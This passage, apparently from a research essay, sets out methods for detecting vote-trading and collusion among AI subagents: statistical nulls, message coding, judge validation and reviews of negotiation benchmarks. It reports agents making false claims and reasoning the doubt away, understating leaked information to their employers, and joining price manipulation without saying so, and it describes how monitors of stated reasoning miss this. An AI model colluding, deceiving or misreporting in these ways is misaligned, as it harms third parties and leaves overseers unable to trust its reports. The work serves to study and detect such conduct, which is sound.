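The simulation also needs a separate probability for each wording of the prompt. If every opponent votes yes 40% of the time under one of eight wordings and never under the other seven, the average is still 5%, but six swaps in 300 would be completed by chance.

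Even a correct simulation of private votes shows only what would happen if the subagents voted in the group as they do alone, and agreeable subagents say yes more often in a group. In an invented example, 100 runs of Table A give subagents 600 chances to cast a vote that goes against their own interest but could belong to a profitable swap. They cast 270 of these votes, or 45%. If they trade, 240 of the 270 might belong to completed swaps, but about 120 (45%) would still be matched if the subagents were merely agreeable and voted without regard to who had helped them.

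A second null distribution can separate these two cases. The experimenter keeps all the group votes but matches security's votes from one run with sales's votes from another run that had the same wording. Reshuffling preserves how often each subagent gives support and breaks any connection between favours:

| Invented group | r | Adjusted for private votes | Adjusted by reshuffling |
|---|---|---|---|
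| Trades in many runs | 0.89 | 0.88 | 0.80 |
| Agrees at random | 0.45 | 0.42 | 0 |
| Says yes every time | 1 | 1 | Undefined |

Only the reshuffled comparison shows that the agreeable group isn't trading support. But when every subagent supports its partner in every run, the reshuffled votes match perfectly too, so the comparison can't distinguish constant trading from constant agreeableness. The experimenter can then compare the group with runs in which nobody can return support. Someone with only old logs has no such runs and can't use votes alone to tell trading from agreeableness.

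Reshuffling also can't control for a cause that affects a single run. If one cheerful opening message makes all three subagents more agreeable, their votes against their own interests will cluster in that run and look like completed swaps.

### Exchanges that the index misses

Three subagents can trade in a circle. In the version of Table A with gains of 10, security could vote for sales's A1, sales for finance's A5, and finance for security's A4. All three attacks would pass, and each subagent would end with 1. No subagent has helped the one that helped it, so r is 0. To look for circles, the experimenter can remove the favours already matched in pairs, take the smallest of the three numbers of favours around each circle, add these up, and compare the total with the same simulations. Guerrero and Matter have a related problem with deals between groups of legislators, where they expect their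 method to detect the bills involved but not every participant.

A subagent may return a favour several votes later, so the experimenter has to choose how much of the record to search for each exchange. A short window will miss some returned favours, while a long one will match more unrelated favours by chance. Suppose two subagents don't trade, but each independently votes yes against its interests 5% of the time. If a window contains one opportunity for each, both will do so in 0.25% of windows. With ten opportunities each, both will do so at least once in about 16% of windows. The experimenter should choose the window before looking at the votes and simulate non-trading subagents with the same number of opportunities.

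Favours can also differ in size. The index would match a vote that loses a subagent 6 points with one that loses its partner 1 point, even if neither subagent had the other in mind. Adding up the points each partner sacrificed would show how equal the exchange was, but a very unequal exchange could still be a trade if one partner's vote was much more valuable to the other.

A voting record also omits any favour returned by means other than a vote. Battaglini and colleagues found that legislators who took part in apparent trading were no more successful at advancing their political agendas, but both those who gave support and those who received it were more likely to be promoted, for example to a party leadership post. A finance subagent could reciprocate a security subagent's vote by giving it a larger budget. The vote would then look unreciprocated unless the experimenter also logged budget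 decisions.

Guerrero and Matter acknowledge that their method misses implicit trades, including packages and favours that legislators exchange before a bill reaches an official vote. Similarly, a sales subagent might withdraw a proposal that the security subagent dislikes, and security might later do the same for sales. Neither proposal would appear in the voting record, so the experimenter should also log drafts and withdrawals.

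## Finding deals in messages and stated reasoning

A voting record can show that two subagents helped each other, but not that they had agreed to. If they could talk, their messages may contain the agreement. It can be hard to identify, because subagents that trade support use many of the same words as those that are only being polite or persuasive.

Searching messages for telltale words is a poor way to find deals. In *Is Anyone Enforcing the Cartel?* (2026), language models trade in a simulated market and can message their rival. A search of one model's messages for words such as "let's", "both" and "together" agreed with a model judge on 74% of messages. The judge, a language model that labels text according to written instructions, found coordination in 71% of the messages, so flagging every message would have agreed with it almost as often. The search counted every "let's", including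 those in taunts such as "Let's see if you're still selling."

### Coding messages and votes

A better scheme defines each code by what the sender commits to:

| Code | When it applies |
|---|---|
| Offer | The sender commits to a specific vote or other benefit that the recipient wants |
| Condition | The sender makes that commitment depend on a specific action by the recipient |
| Acceptance | The recipient commits to that action |
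| Delivery | A subagent casts the vote it promised |
| Courtesy | The message contains thanks, praise or goodwill, but no specific commitment |

A message can have more than one code, but arguments about a proposal's merits are not coded. Delivery is judged from the voting log, since a subagent can claim to have kept a promise that it broke.

In this invented exchange, sales and security talk privately about A1 and A3 from Table A, and each then votes without seeing the other's vote:

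| Event | Code | Deal |
|---|---|---|
| Sales thanks security for its quick work during an outage | Courtesy | None |
| Sales promises to vote for A3 if security votes for A1 | Offer and condition | 1 |
| Security argues that A1 will lead to more intrusions | None | None |
| Security agrees to vote for A1 anyway | Acceptance | 1 |
| Security votes for A1, which passes | Delivery | 1 |
| Sales votes against A3, which fails | Broken promise | 1 |

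The deal number links each commitment to the vote that should follow. Here security voted as promised but sales didn't, so the exchange is incomplete, although it still led to an attack.

The code for conditions is the easiest to apply wrongly. *SPIN-Bench* (2025) has a model annotate messages from Diplomacy, a board game in which players negotiate before moving their armies. The model records whether a message contains a proposal, whether the proposal benefits both sides or only one, and whether the message uses conditional planning, such as an if-then format. These labels are useful, but an "if" doesn't always signal a bargain. One of the market messages in *Is Anyone Enforcing the Cartel?* was "I'll buy if you sell", which describes a trader doing the opposite of its rival. The coder should therefore mark a condition only when the sender is asking for the action in the "if" clause.

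The voting software can make it easier to link messages to votes. In *Knowing Whom to Trust is not Enough*, each voter returns its private reasoning, a public statement and its vote as separate fields of one reply, so the experimenter can directly compare what a subagent told the others with how it voted.

*Democratizing Diplomacy* (2025) uses two judges for a similar comparison. The first identifies and classifies a player's promises, and the second checks whether the player's next orders fulfil them, counting a failure to act as a broken promise. Players broke promises of support and attack most often. When a negotiation might contain several promises, the first judge keeps only the one it is most confident about. A vote-trading experiment can't keep just one promise, because it needs both halves of the deal.

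*The Politician, the Liar, and the Obedient Worker* (Seyedin, Yun and colleagues, 2026) comes closest to coding votes exchanged for favours. Five agents contributed to a shared pool, and in many runs they periodically elected a manager who could reward or punish them. Candidates could privately offer rewards for votes. Where the researchers could trace both the vote and the reward, both sides fulfilled only 18% of the deals. The voter broke 39% and the manager broke 33%.

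Those percentages depend on which messages count as deals. Seyedin and colleagues define a deal offer as a reward for a vote, and coordination as agreeing on contributions without trading votes or favours. But one of their examples of a deal offer is a Qwen agent proposing to contribute ten tokens if the recipient does the same, which fits their definition of coordination better. They acknowledge that they haven't validated the categories against human judgement.

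### Favour offers in a simulated office

Taraz and colleagues went further in their *Trilemma* study by comparing agents' offers with the reasoning that preceded them. Two agents represented Alice and Carol, who had to split two tasks and both wanted the one that avoided Bob, because of past harassment. The agent chairing the discussion pressed them for reasons. In the main experiment, the seven open-weight models were tested in 70 runs. Both agents wanted the same task in 65 of these, and only 11 of those 65 ended with both tasks staffed. One way an agent could try to break the deadlock was to offer the other a favour.

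A judge running GPT-5.6 Terra checked each turn separately for offers. It received the agent's posted messages and the 12 messages before each, but not the agent's reasoning. An offer had to give the colleague something in connection with who took which task. Examples included first pick of the next round of tasks, help with a handover, and a say in the task the colleague didn't get. General offers of help, scheduling, and just claiming or giving up a task didn't count. The judge marked each offer as new, renewed or an acceptance, and quoted the supporting words.

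The researchers then examined Qwen3.8-Flash more closely, using 60 runs with two competing agents in each. They reviewed every extracted offer by hand and kept those that committed the agent's employee to a future action outside the task assignment. They grouped repeated offers of the same benefit to the same person into threads, which left 81 threads.

A second judge, running Claude Sonnet 5.5, read the agent's full reasoning at the turn where each offer first appeared and whenever the agent renewed it:

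| Category | What the reasoning shows | Threads |
|---|---|---|
| Consolation | The agent declines the unwanted task and offers to help whoever takes it | 24 |
| Strategic | The agent works out what it could offer to make the other employee give way | 23 |
| Rhetorical | The agent gives no thought to the offer, which seems to be a figure of speech | 20 |
| Gratitude | The agent thanks the other employee for giving way | 9 |
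| Other | The agent has some other purpose | 5 |

The judge classified only 28% of the threads as strategic, so counting every offer as an attempt to trade would have greatly overstated the bargaining. The judge could still have missed some bargains, because it labeled an offer with an explicit condition as strategic only if the reasoning supported that label. It could also have counted too many, because it chose the strategic label when that purpose seemed tied with others in importance.

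Of the 240 quotations the second judge gave as evidence for its categories, 231 matched the transcript word for word, so it rarely invented evidence, but it could still have put a real quotation in the wrong category. Reviewing the extracted offers by hand removed the first judge's false alarms but could not recover offers it had missed. A different judge decided whether agents used a calendar conflict as an excuse, and a human who answered the same five questions about 17 runs agreed with it on all 85 answers. A similar check of the first judge on a random sample of turns, including some where it found no offer, would show how many offers it misses.

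Even a correctly identified offer is weak evidence of a trade. Claude Opus 5 mostly promised support "regardless of who ends up on the ticket", which gave the other side no reason to concede. One Qwen agent promised access to meetings that its own employee did not attend. No employee had authorised any of the favours that agents offered, and these offers almost never won a concession. A completed exchange, in which the recipient has accepted and each side has done something the other wanted, is stronger evidence because it rules out politeness and empty promises. Private ballots are still needed to show that the support was a concession.

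### When words and actions differ

In *A Push Down the Mountain*, Margolin (2026) measured agreement in words and in action separately. He had the model Gemma 3 12B play a Deutsche Bank silver trader, using chats from a real price-fixing lawsuit. Another bank, UBS, asked the agent to help push the price through levels that would trigger its clients' automatic orders. The main experiment had 50 simulated episodes with six requests in each. UBS worded the requests neutrally or stressed shared losses or gains, and sometimes added that the outcome depended on the agent.

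The action measure recorded whether the agent traded in the direction UBS wanted. For the word measure, graders labelled its chat replies as agreement, refusal, noncommittal, or not responding to a request. They saw UBS's messages only in the neutral wording, to conceal the condition. The counts below are out of 60 requests for each wording, and the last column follows from the published counts of mismatches:

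| UBS's wording | Agreed in words | Traded as asked | Did both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neutral | 1 | 3 | 0 |
| Shared losses | 20 | 15 | 2 |
| Shared gains | 0 | 6 | 0 |
| Losses, with blame | 7 | 20 | 0 |
| Gains, with credit | 5 | 11 | 0 |

The agent agreed 33 times and traded as asked 55 times, but did both only twice. If agreeing and trading had been unrelated within each wording, about eight overlaps would be expected. Someone reading only the chat would have missed 53 of the 55 trades and raised 31 false alarms. Agreement was even more common on days when the market was closed and the agent had no position to risk. On those days it reached 80% of replies under the shared-loss wording, compared with 20% under the neutral one.

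Some of the mismatch may come from the measures. The graders labelled only the direct reply to UBS, so they would miss an agreement sent a step or two later. The trade measure counts any trade in the right direction, even if the agent had its own reason to make it. In Table A, the equivalent mistake would be treating every yes vote as part of a deal. Margolin also added the word measure after the runs, and nearly all the results come from one fairly small model.

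Inconsistent grading is an unlikely explanation. An independent grader gave the same label to 232 of 247 replies, or 94%. A second check, covering 569 replies from all the experiments, found 92% agreement. Cohen's kappa, which corrects for agreement by chance, was 0.91 and 0.88. Its formula is

κ = (p_o - p_e)/(1 - p_e),

where p_o is the observed agreement and p_e is the agreement expected if the graders assigned labels independently at their usual rates. This correction matters more when deals are rare. If two graders each mark a random 2% of messages as offers, they will agree on about 96% of messages, but kappa will be zero. An experimenter should therefore report kappa for each code, since high agreement on courtesy could hide poor agreement on conditions.

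In *Colosseum*, Nakamura, Kumar and colleagues (2026) found a similar gap in groups of agents that were supposed to maximise a shared score. A judge read the conversations for signs of collusion, and the researchers separately measured how far the agents' choices fell short of what the group would normally achieve. Agents often planned to collude but chose actions that weren't collusive, which the researchers call "collusion on paper". They conclude that neither conversations nor actions alone are enough to detect collusion.

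They suggest that such plans may fail because the agents coordinate badly or can't take the actions they want. In a vote-trading experiment, a broken promise could also be a mistake. If sales promises to vote for A3 but votes for A4, the experimenter can ask a fresh copy of the model which vote the promise required before concluding that sales betrayed its partner.

### What stated reasoning leaves out

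Many models write out their reasoning before they act. This text might reveal why a subagent voted as it did, but Margolin's experiment shows how much it can omit. When UBS stressed shared losses, the agent traded as asked in 25% of cases, up from 5% under neutral wording. The wording probably caused the increase, since the trading instructions stayed the same. Yet the agent's reasoning used words about loss no more often than it did under neutral wording.

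The agent also never named the misconduct in its reasoning in the 55 cases where it went along. It named the misconduct in 52 of the 245 cases where it declined, or 21%. Naming the misconduct was therefore a sign of refusal, but the agent usually declined without naming it. Asking the model directly was no more helpful for telling the two groups apart. The average probability that it would call the request market manipulation was 16.2% where it had gone along and 15.7% where it had not.

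An agent's reasoning can also change before it acts. In the main *Trilemma* experiment, 41 of the 135 agents that tried to avoid Bob made false claims, and 20 of them had acknowledged in their reasoning that the claim was false. In 18 of those 20 cases, the agent then argued the doubt away, and 12 ended up treating the claim as true. Taraz and colleagues warn that a monitor that looks only for stated intent to deceive would miss most of this behaviour. A security subagent might similarly first note that it wants support for A3 and later describe its vote for A1 as teamwork. The judge should therefore read all the reasoning before a vote, including any purpose the subagent later reinterprets.

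An agent's explanation afterwards can't be relied on either. In about 5 of 38 cases where an agent had disclosed private information, it understated what it had revealed when it reported to its employee. Some developers also don't release their models' raw reasoning. Taraz and colleagues could not read it for Claude Opus 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol, so they limited their main analysis of reasoning to open-weight models.

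The prompt can also distort the stated reasoning. The voting prompt in *Knowing Whom to Trust is not Enough* suggests points to weigh, including whether the proposer's stated rationale matches its past votes. A voter that mentions past votes may just be following the prompt, so an experiment on support-trading should ask for reasons without suggesting any.

Reasoning is still worth recording. If security writes before the vote that it will accept A1 to get A3, that is evidence of a trade, but the experimenter learns little if it writes nothing of the kind. The return effect doesn't depend on the subagent stating its reasons, so it should take precedence when the two conflict.

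### Testing a judge on planted trades

Before using a judge to look for unknown deals, experimenters should test it on runs where they already know whether a deal was made. A *planted trade* is a deal the experimenter puts into a run for this test. For example, the software could have sales offer its vote on A3 in return for security's vote on A1, then have both subagents vote as agreed.

Each run with a planted trade needs a matched run without one. The two should have the same proposals, number of messages and final votes, so that the judge can't identify the trades from the tally. In the matched run, security might vote for A1 because sales persuades it that the attack will do little damage. Other matched runs could contain thanks, unconditional help or an offer that security rejects. If the runs without trades contained only small talk, a judge could score well by flagging every serious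 discussion.

Scripted deals may be clearer than the ones subagents make themselves, which would inflate the detection rate. The binding-swap condition provides more natural examples, because the subagents negotiate freely and the software records any agreement they sign. The experimenter can remove that record from the transcript and ask the judge whether a deal took place. If subagents are instructed to trade, the experimenter should check that they did, because agents can plan to collude and then not do it. The experimenter should write the judge's instructions using one set of runs and test them on another.

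Suppose the judge detects 90% of planted trades and raises false alarms in 5% of runs without one. If trades occur in 2% of the runs it later examines, the expected results for 10,000 runs are:

| | Trade | No trade | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alarm | 180 | 490 | 670 |
| No alarm | 20 | 9,310 | 9,330 |
| Total | 200 | 9,800 | 10,000 |

Only 180 of the 670 alarms are real, or about 27%. The judge is right about most runs, but runs without trades are so common that the 5% it wrongly flags outnumber the real trades. In a test set where half the runs contain trades, about 95% of the same judge's alarms would be correct, a figure that would greatly overstate how reliable its alarms are in a working system where trades are rare.

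The false-alarm rate is uncertain. If the 5% came from 10 false alarms in 200 matched runs, the 95% Wilson interval is 2.7% to 9%. The share of alarms that are real could then be anywhere from about 40% down to 17%, even if the detection rate and the frequency of trades are exactly right. For 90% of alarms to be real, the false-alarm rate would have to fall to about 0.2%. Showing that it was this low would take about 1,500 runs without trades and no false alarms.

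Checking the votes can remove many false alarms with less work. The experimenter could keep only the alarms where both subagents voted as the supposed deal required and against their own payoffs. If this removed 90% of the false alarms and none of the real ones, 180 of the remaining 229 would be real, or 79%. But it would also remove deals that one side broke, so the experimenter should count those separately. Reviewing the remaining alarms by hand would be much less work than reading all 10,000 runs.

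The experimenter can also estimate how common trades are without knowing which alarms are real. If a is the share of runs with an alarm, d the detection rate and f the false-alarm rate, the estimated share with a trade is

(a - f)/(d - f).

With the numbers above, the estimate is (0.067 - 0.05)/(0.90 - 0.05), or 2%. When trades are rare, a small error in the false-alarm rate can change the estimate a lot. If the true false-alarm rate were 6.7% rather than 5%, the same number of alarms would be consistent with no trades.

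False-alarm rates may also differ between conditions. Subagents that talk in public might exchange more thanks and general promises of help than those that talk in private, and the judge might mistake some of these for offers. Public talk would then seem to produce more deals even if the true number were the same. The planted trades and matched runs should therefore cover every condition the experimenter plans to compare.

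## What negotiation benchmarks show about trading across issues

To trade support, a subagent must be able to work out what to give up and what to ask for. Negotiation benchmarks test a similar skill, because agents do well in them by conceding on issues that matter less to them in return for gains on issues that matter more. Negotiation researchers call this logrolling, using the word in a milder sense for trades that usually leave everyone involved better off.

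*Iterative Policy Optimization* gives an example in which two agents divide three books, a hat and two balls. The first agent values each book and each ball at 2 points and the hat at nothing. The second values the hat at 6, each ball at 2 and the books at nothing. If the first takes the books and one ball, and the second takes the hat and the other ball, each scores 8, and no other division has a higher combined score. This trade harms nobody outside the negotiation, so a model could be excellent at dividing items this way and still refuse to swap votes on A1 and A3 when the swap would harm finance.

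### Six parties with private scores

A common multi-party test is based on a "scorable game", a role-play exercise from negotiation courses. Abdelnabi, Gomaa and colleagues adapted one for language models in *Cooperation, Competition, and Maliciousness* (2023). Six parties negotiate over a construction project. One proposes it and another funds it. The rest include parties that would benefit, parties that want restrictions, such as environmentalists, and parties that oppose the project because it would disrupt their work or living conditions. They must settle five issues with three to five options each, which makes 720 possible deals.

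Each party has a minimum acceptable score and a private sheet that assigns points to every option, up to a total of 100. The parties weight the issues differently, so they have something to exchange. Over 24 turns, the agents support earlier proposals or make new ones, and each sees only the last six messages. The proposer then names a final deal. The deal succeeds if at least five parties reach their minimums, including the proposer and the funder, who each hold a veto. Otherwise, every party gets a fallback score, which is usually its minimum.

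With the best prompt, GPT-4's final deal satisfied at least five parties in 81% of games and all six in 33%. When Abdelnabi and colleagues removed an instruction to infer the other parties' preferences, these rates fell to 60% and 15%, as one would expect if the agents were trading across issues. But adding an instruction to calculate the score of each earlier deal cut the rate for at least five parties from 81% to 45%, so the results depend heavily on the prompt.

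The agents also never vote. García, Hájková and colleagues (2025) point out in *Reproducibility Study of Cooperation, Competition, and Maliciousness* that the software counts a party as accepting any deal that reaches its minimum. So no party can support a deal that harms it, or withhold its support to get something else.

The success rule even allows a deal that leaves one party below its minimum. This happened to one of the four parties without a veto in about 48% of GPT-4's games (the difference between 81% and 33%). Under a similar rule, the hosting company's package of A1 and A3 would count as a success even though finance loses.

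### Reaching the same deals without negotiating

García and colleagues suspected that the proposer could guess what the other parties wanted without talking to them. The shared instructions describe every issue and give the parties names that suggest their priorities, such as the Environmental League and the Department of Tourism. They tested GPT-4o mini and Qwen 2.5 32B in a single-agent version, in which the proposer received the opening deal, reasoned about it alone once or six times, and then named the final deal. In many scenarios, the results were comparable to those of a full six-agent negotiation.

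A deal that suits five parties is therefore poor evidence that any of them exchanged concessions. A single planner working from guesses, such as the chair of a composite agent, can reach the same deal.

Carrasco Pollo, Kapetangeorgis and colleagues (2026), in *[Re] Benchmarking LLM Capabilities in Negotiation through Scoreable Games*, went further and removed the language model. In their simple program, each party takes the current deal and goes through the issues in random order, switching each to its own best option until it reaches its minimum. Then the next party does the same. The program never considers what anyone else wants. The table compares it with the original GPT-4 results and also shows how many deals in each game meet the success rule:

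| Game | GPT-4: five or more parties satisfied | GPT-4: all six | Program: five or more | Program: all six | Acceptable deals that satisfy all six |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base | 81% | 33% | 63% | 47% | 12 of 55 |
| Game 1 | 65% | 10% | 79% | 70% | 21 of 57 |
| Game 2 | 70% | 40% | 68% | 58% | 18 of 57 |
| Game 3 | 86% | 81% | 83% | 82% | 35 of 55 |

The program satisfied all six parties more often than GPT-4 in every game, though by only one point in Game 3. It has the advantage of never miscalculating a score. Even so, if a program with no model of its partners can do this well, success in these games doesn't require trading.

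The apparent benefit of inferring preferences didn't carry over to other models either. Carrasco Pollo and colleagues tested all 16 combinations of four optional reasoning steps. With all four steps removed, GPT-4o mini had its highest success rate, 65%, and Qwen2.5-72B tied its highest, 95%.

Some models consistently left a party out. Qwen2.5-72B reached an acceptable deal in 17 of 20 base games, but none of those deals satisfied all six parties. If it had picked at random from the 55 acceptable deals, the chance of this result would have been about 1.5%. A majority imposed these deals on one party, but the game's results don't show whether the others had traded for them or wanted the same things. The payoffs clearly matter, since all of the same model's successful deals in Game 3 satisfied all six parties.

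The games are also an unreliable way to rank models. Mistral-Small beat GPT-4o mini 40% to 15% in Game 2 but lost 0% to 55% in Game 3. Carrasco Pollo and colleagues also found scoring errors. For example, if the proposer failed to give a valid final deal, the software used the proposer's last valid one, which inflated the success rate. The base game is nearly too easy for newer models. A version of Llama 70B trained on the outputs of the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1 satisfied at least five parties in 90% of games and all six in 65%.

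Counting deals also hides differences between models in simpler benchmarks. In *Diagnosing LLM Negotiation Agents Beyond Deal Rate*, Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) had 13 models bargain with a simulated buyer or seller. The leading models nearly always reached a deal when one was possible, but they differed in how much of the available gain they kept. Price was the only issue, so an agent that conceded on it could not ask for a concession on another issue in return. A test of trading needs at least two issues and a measure of what each side gave up on one and gained on the other.

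### Knowing a partner's priorities without using them

Cosentino, Shekkizhar and colleagues (2026), in *Counterparty Modeling is Not Strategy*, measured both. They had Qwen3-235B play a buyer and a seller negotiating over ten terms of a car purchase, including the price, model, interior and warranty. Each side's priorities varied at random between negotiations. In some conditions, one or both sides received a ranked list of the other's priorities.

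An agent that knows its partner's priorities should be able to give way where doing so is cheap and ask for more where it counts. But the information mostly helped the buyer, whoever received it. In the table, 0 is a side's walk-away point and 1 is its ideal contract, and each condition had 100 negotiations:

| Who knew the other's priorities | Buyer's average score | Seller's average score | No deal |
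|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | 0.650 | 0.446 | 13% |
| Buyer | 0.666 | 0.440 | 12% |
| Seller | 0.719 | 0.402 | 22% |
| Both | 0.729 | 0.419 | 14% |

When only the seller had the list, the buyer's score rose by 0.069, more than three times the standard error of the difference. The seller's score fell by 0.044, only 1.7 standard errors, so the evidence that the information didn't help the seller is stronger than the evidence that it hurt.

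The agents had understood the list. Cosentino and colleagues used another model to extract each agent's beliefs about its partner from its written reasoning. They counted a belief as correct if it named one of the partner's five main priorities and the right direction, such as a lower price. Informed buyers' accuracy passed 70% by the middle of the negotiation.

The agents then gave way without getting much back. When the buyer and seller wanted different models, interiors, warranties or service packages, the buyer got its choice in 63% to 91% of cases, depending on the term. The average price when the seller gave way on the model or interior differed by less than $1,000 from the average when the buyer gave way. The final price was closely related to the first price mentioned and only weakly related to how much either side cared about price.

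Cosentino and colleagues also checked each turn on which an agent moved towards its partner's wishes, and found that the agent's gain on its own main priorities was typically near zero or negative. This measure would miss a favour returned several turns later, but the final contracts don't show sellers recovering what they gave up either.

In a vote on A1, the same habit would pass the attack through agreeableness, without a trade.

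To test whether the agents only needed a push to think in terms of exchange, Cosentino and colleagues made both sides state, before every offer, one thing they would give and one thing they wanted in return. When both sides knew each other's priorities, the share of negotiations without a deal rose from 13% to 20%, but with 100 negotiations in each condition, that difference could be due to chance. The contracts were no more efficient. Their average distance from the nearest contract that couldn't be improved for one side without hurting the other was 0.058 with the requirement and 0.053 without it.

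The proposed exchanges often made sense individually, but one side's proposal interfered with the other's. Giving subagents a similar form might therefore fill the message log with offers without producing more completed trades.

### Learning to trade from the final score

Training can make trading more common without rewarding it directly. *Iterative Policy Optimization* trained a small model, Qwen-2.5-7B, on Deal or No Deal, the game with the books, hat and balls. In each of four rounds, the researchers collected 400 conversations, fitted a second model to predict the agent's eventual score from each message, and trained the agent to write messages with higher predicted scores. The agent's partner was an untrained copy of the same model. The reward was the agent's points, reduced by 10% for each extra turn.

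On 100 divisions that the agent had not seen in training, its average reward rose from 0.52 to 0.70. Claude Sonnet 4 compared 300 pairs of conversations from before and after training and found these changes in the agent's behaviour:

| Behaviour | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Trades one type of item for another | 72.3% | 80.3% |
| Uses what the partner said about its preferences | 82.7% | 91.3% |
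| Reveals what items are worth to it | 71.3% | 57.0% |
| Claims every item of the type it values most | 49.0% | 61.3% |

The agent was already trading in most conversations, so training strengthened an existing behavior. Part of the higher reward came from reaching agreement more often and sooner. As in the car negotiations, the model could propose a sensible exchange before it could complete one. In the division described earlier, the untrained agent offered on its second turn to give up the hat in return for the books and balls, but the two sides then kept recalculating their scores and never settled. After training, the agent closed a deal in four turns.

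The same training had different effects in other games. In a job interview with five issues, the recruiter more often conceded on terms that mattered to the candidate while holding firm on its own priorities (79.7% of conversations, up from 52.0%). In a two-party game that borrowed its issues from Abdelnabi and colleagues, the agent mainly learned to ask about the other side's priorities and propose a complete deal sooner. In a game about sharing camping supplies, it made fewer concessions than before.

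A developer who trains each subagent to raise its own score could therefore make the subagents better at trading without intending to. But Deal or No Deal has no third party, and the agent in the example gave up a hat that was worth nothing to it. This training doesn't show whether the agent would accept a real loss on one issue, or whether it would avoid a trade that harmed a third party.

### Votes that depend on trust

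Repeated games also let parties return favours from earlier games. In *Knowing Whom to Trust is not Enough*, the same five parties play 20 consecutive games. They take turns proposing a complete deal on five issues, and a deal passes if four parties accept it. One party secretly wants every negotiation to fail. After each game, each party scores how much it trusts each of the others, and only these scores carry over to the next game.

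The agents soon identified the saboteur, but trust scores alone didn't produce significantly more agreements. The largest improvement came when the prompt also explained how to use the scores in proposals and votes. In one set of games with Grok 4.1 Fast, agreement rose from 45.5% without trust scores to 68.5% with scores and guidance. The same guidance helped less when the scores were uninformative, with agreement at 49.0% when every score was fixed at the same value and 55.5% when the scores were random.

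The researchers also gave guided agents the scores that unguided agents had formed. With one scoring method, agreement rose from 35.5% to 66.0%. Like the sellers, who had known what buyers wanted, the unguided agents had known whom to trust but made little use of that knowledge.

Some of the conditions for support-trading were present. Agents agreed to acceptable offers 9 to 40 percentage points more often when they trusted the proposer than when they distrusted it. When free to choose their own criteria for trust, they gave 73% to 77% of the weight to consistency and willingness to compromise. A party that had compromised in one game could therefore expect its offers to be accepted more often in the next. However, most of the distrusted proposals came from the saboteur and may have been worse in other ways.

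Proposers also learned to build coalitions that left out the party they distrusted. They did this in at most 13% of coded proposals when they had no trust scores, and in 41% to 52% when they had scores and guidance. Leaving out a saboteur is reasonable, but a majority could use the same skill to leave out finance.

The agents were much worse at noticing when their own vote mattered. Many negotiations failed because one honest party, as well as the saboteur, rejected a good deal. In just 0.8% of these cases, the honest party's written reasoning showed that it recognised its vote would decide the outcome. The agents may have noticed more than they wrote down, but a subagent that doesn't see when its vote is decisive will have trouble knowing when it has support to trade.

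Trust never led an agent to accept a deal below its minimum. But the researchers had focused on Gemini 2.5 Flash and the reasoning version of Grok partly because these models respected their minimums even without trust scores, so the result is only weak evidence that models in general wouldn't take a loss now to earn goodwill for later.

Other models accepted losses when they had nothing to gain. With reasoning turned off and no trust scores, GPT-5.4 Mini reached agreement in 99.5% of games, and the rate of agreements in which an agent accepted less than its minimum was 67.8%. With reasoning on, that rate was 14.7%. An accepted deal ended the game, and these agents carried no trust into the next one, so no agent could repay the concession. In a voting experiment, a model like this would cast many votes against its own interests without trading.

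### From ability to disposition

Judging by these results, many models can probably recognise a simple exchange, but completing one over a long negotiation is harder, at least for the models tested. Making the swaps in Table A should be easier than negotiating a car purchase, because the subagents can see all the payoffs and each swap involves only two votes. Some newer models also offer favours readily, as Claude Opus 5 did in Taraz and colleagues' staffing talks.

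The benchmarks don't show whether models would choose to trade support, because most of their prompts include an instruction to seek a deal. In the cooperative version of the six-party game, for example, agents are told that any deal above their minimum is better than none. Agents can also act against a third party when told to. Abdelnabi and colleagues instructed one agent to isolate another by promoting deals that the target would oppose, and Carrasco Pollo and colleagues confirmed that naming a target lowered that party's score. An agent that follows such an instruction might not have thought of the strategy on its own.

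The setting may matter too, since a model that trades freely over the size of a building might be more careful when the issue is an attack. Carrasco Pollo and colleagues found that all the original games, and ten more they generated with the same prompt, were about construction projects. After they removed words such as "project" from the prompt, it also produced a negotiation over a military budget, which is much closer to Snyder's subject.

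### Measurements to add to a scorable game

An experimenter could turn a scorable game into a test of support-trading with these additions:

- **Separate votes.** The parties vote on each issue, with a stated default if the proposal fails. A single vote on the whole deal hides which parts each party opposed.
- **Votes cast by the models.** A party can then support a proposal that lowers its score, or reject one that raises it.
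- **Harm to outsiders.** Some options harm people who are not at the table.
- **Solo comparisons.** A single agent and the random-order program work from the same score sheets. Neutral names such as "Party 3" make it harder to guess priorities without talking.

The experimenter can then reuse the measurements from Table A on each issue: private ballots, runs in which a party can't repay support, severity ratings, a log of offers and deliveries, and the pivotal share. The experimenter can also ask a copy of each voter whether it expected its vote to decide the outcome.

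Suppose an environmental party in an invented airport game scores 12 if the airport stays as it is and 5 if it gets a second runway, so its sincere vote is against the runway. It also scores 10 for a small conservation fund and 30 for a large one. If it votes for the runway in exchange for the developer's vote for the large fund, it gives up 7 points to gain 20. This concession would be visible in the separate votes and private ballots, but the final deal alone would show only that the party finished above its minimum.

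The score sheets also need to make such a trade possible. Under majority rule with six parties, a proposal needs four votes, so one extra vote can pass a harmful option only if exactly three parties already support it. The original games were designed around complete deals, so the experimenter would have to check each issue for this condition and change the scores where it fails.

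## What voting experiments and conflict simulations show

Software decided which parties accepted a deal in the six-party negotiation game, but the models in Ali's bargaining games cast binding votes themselves. Every plan had fixed payoffs for three constituencies, each with its own representative. If a plan failed, each constituency received a fallback payoff.

In an early study, GPT-4.1 played all three representatives and chose from menus of eight plans. One representative, the agenda setter, made an offer, the other two replied with counteroffers, and the agenda setter then put one plan to a vote. In 12 of the 18 games, the representatives' interests conflicted, and only one plan on the menu would have left everyone better off.

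In these games, majority rule passed 15 of 24 offers, all harmful to one constituency, while unanimity passed only two. Each of the 15 drew at least one "no", so the same votes would have blocked them all under unanimity. But the vetoes mostly led to deadlock. Under unanimity, the agenda setter put the plan that helped everyone to a vote only twice, and the other two representatives never nominated it.

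In the final experiment, Qwen3-Next-80B played 60 games in two versions under unanimity. The voters, who blocked all 83 harmful offers, were more competent than the proposers. One game had these payoffs:

| Plan | Proposer | Second party | Third party |
|---|---|---|---|
| Requested by the second party | 51 | 58 | 60 |
| Offered by the proposer | 77 | 33 | 71 |
| Another compromise | 57 | 47 | 50 |
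| Fallback | 41 | 42 | 42 |

Accepting the offer would have lost the second party 9 points. It rejected the offer, and everyone received the fallback. The proposer ended with 41 points, but the other compromise could have given it 57.

In all 60 games, the party at risk asked for a plan that helped everyone, but proposers that didn't see how many constituencies would gain put such a plan to a vote only six times. Choosing proposals at random would have put one to a vote in about half the games.

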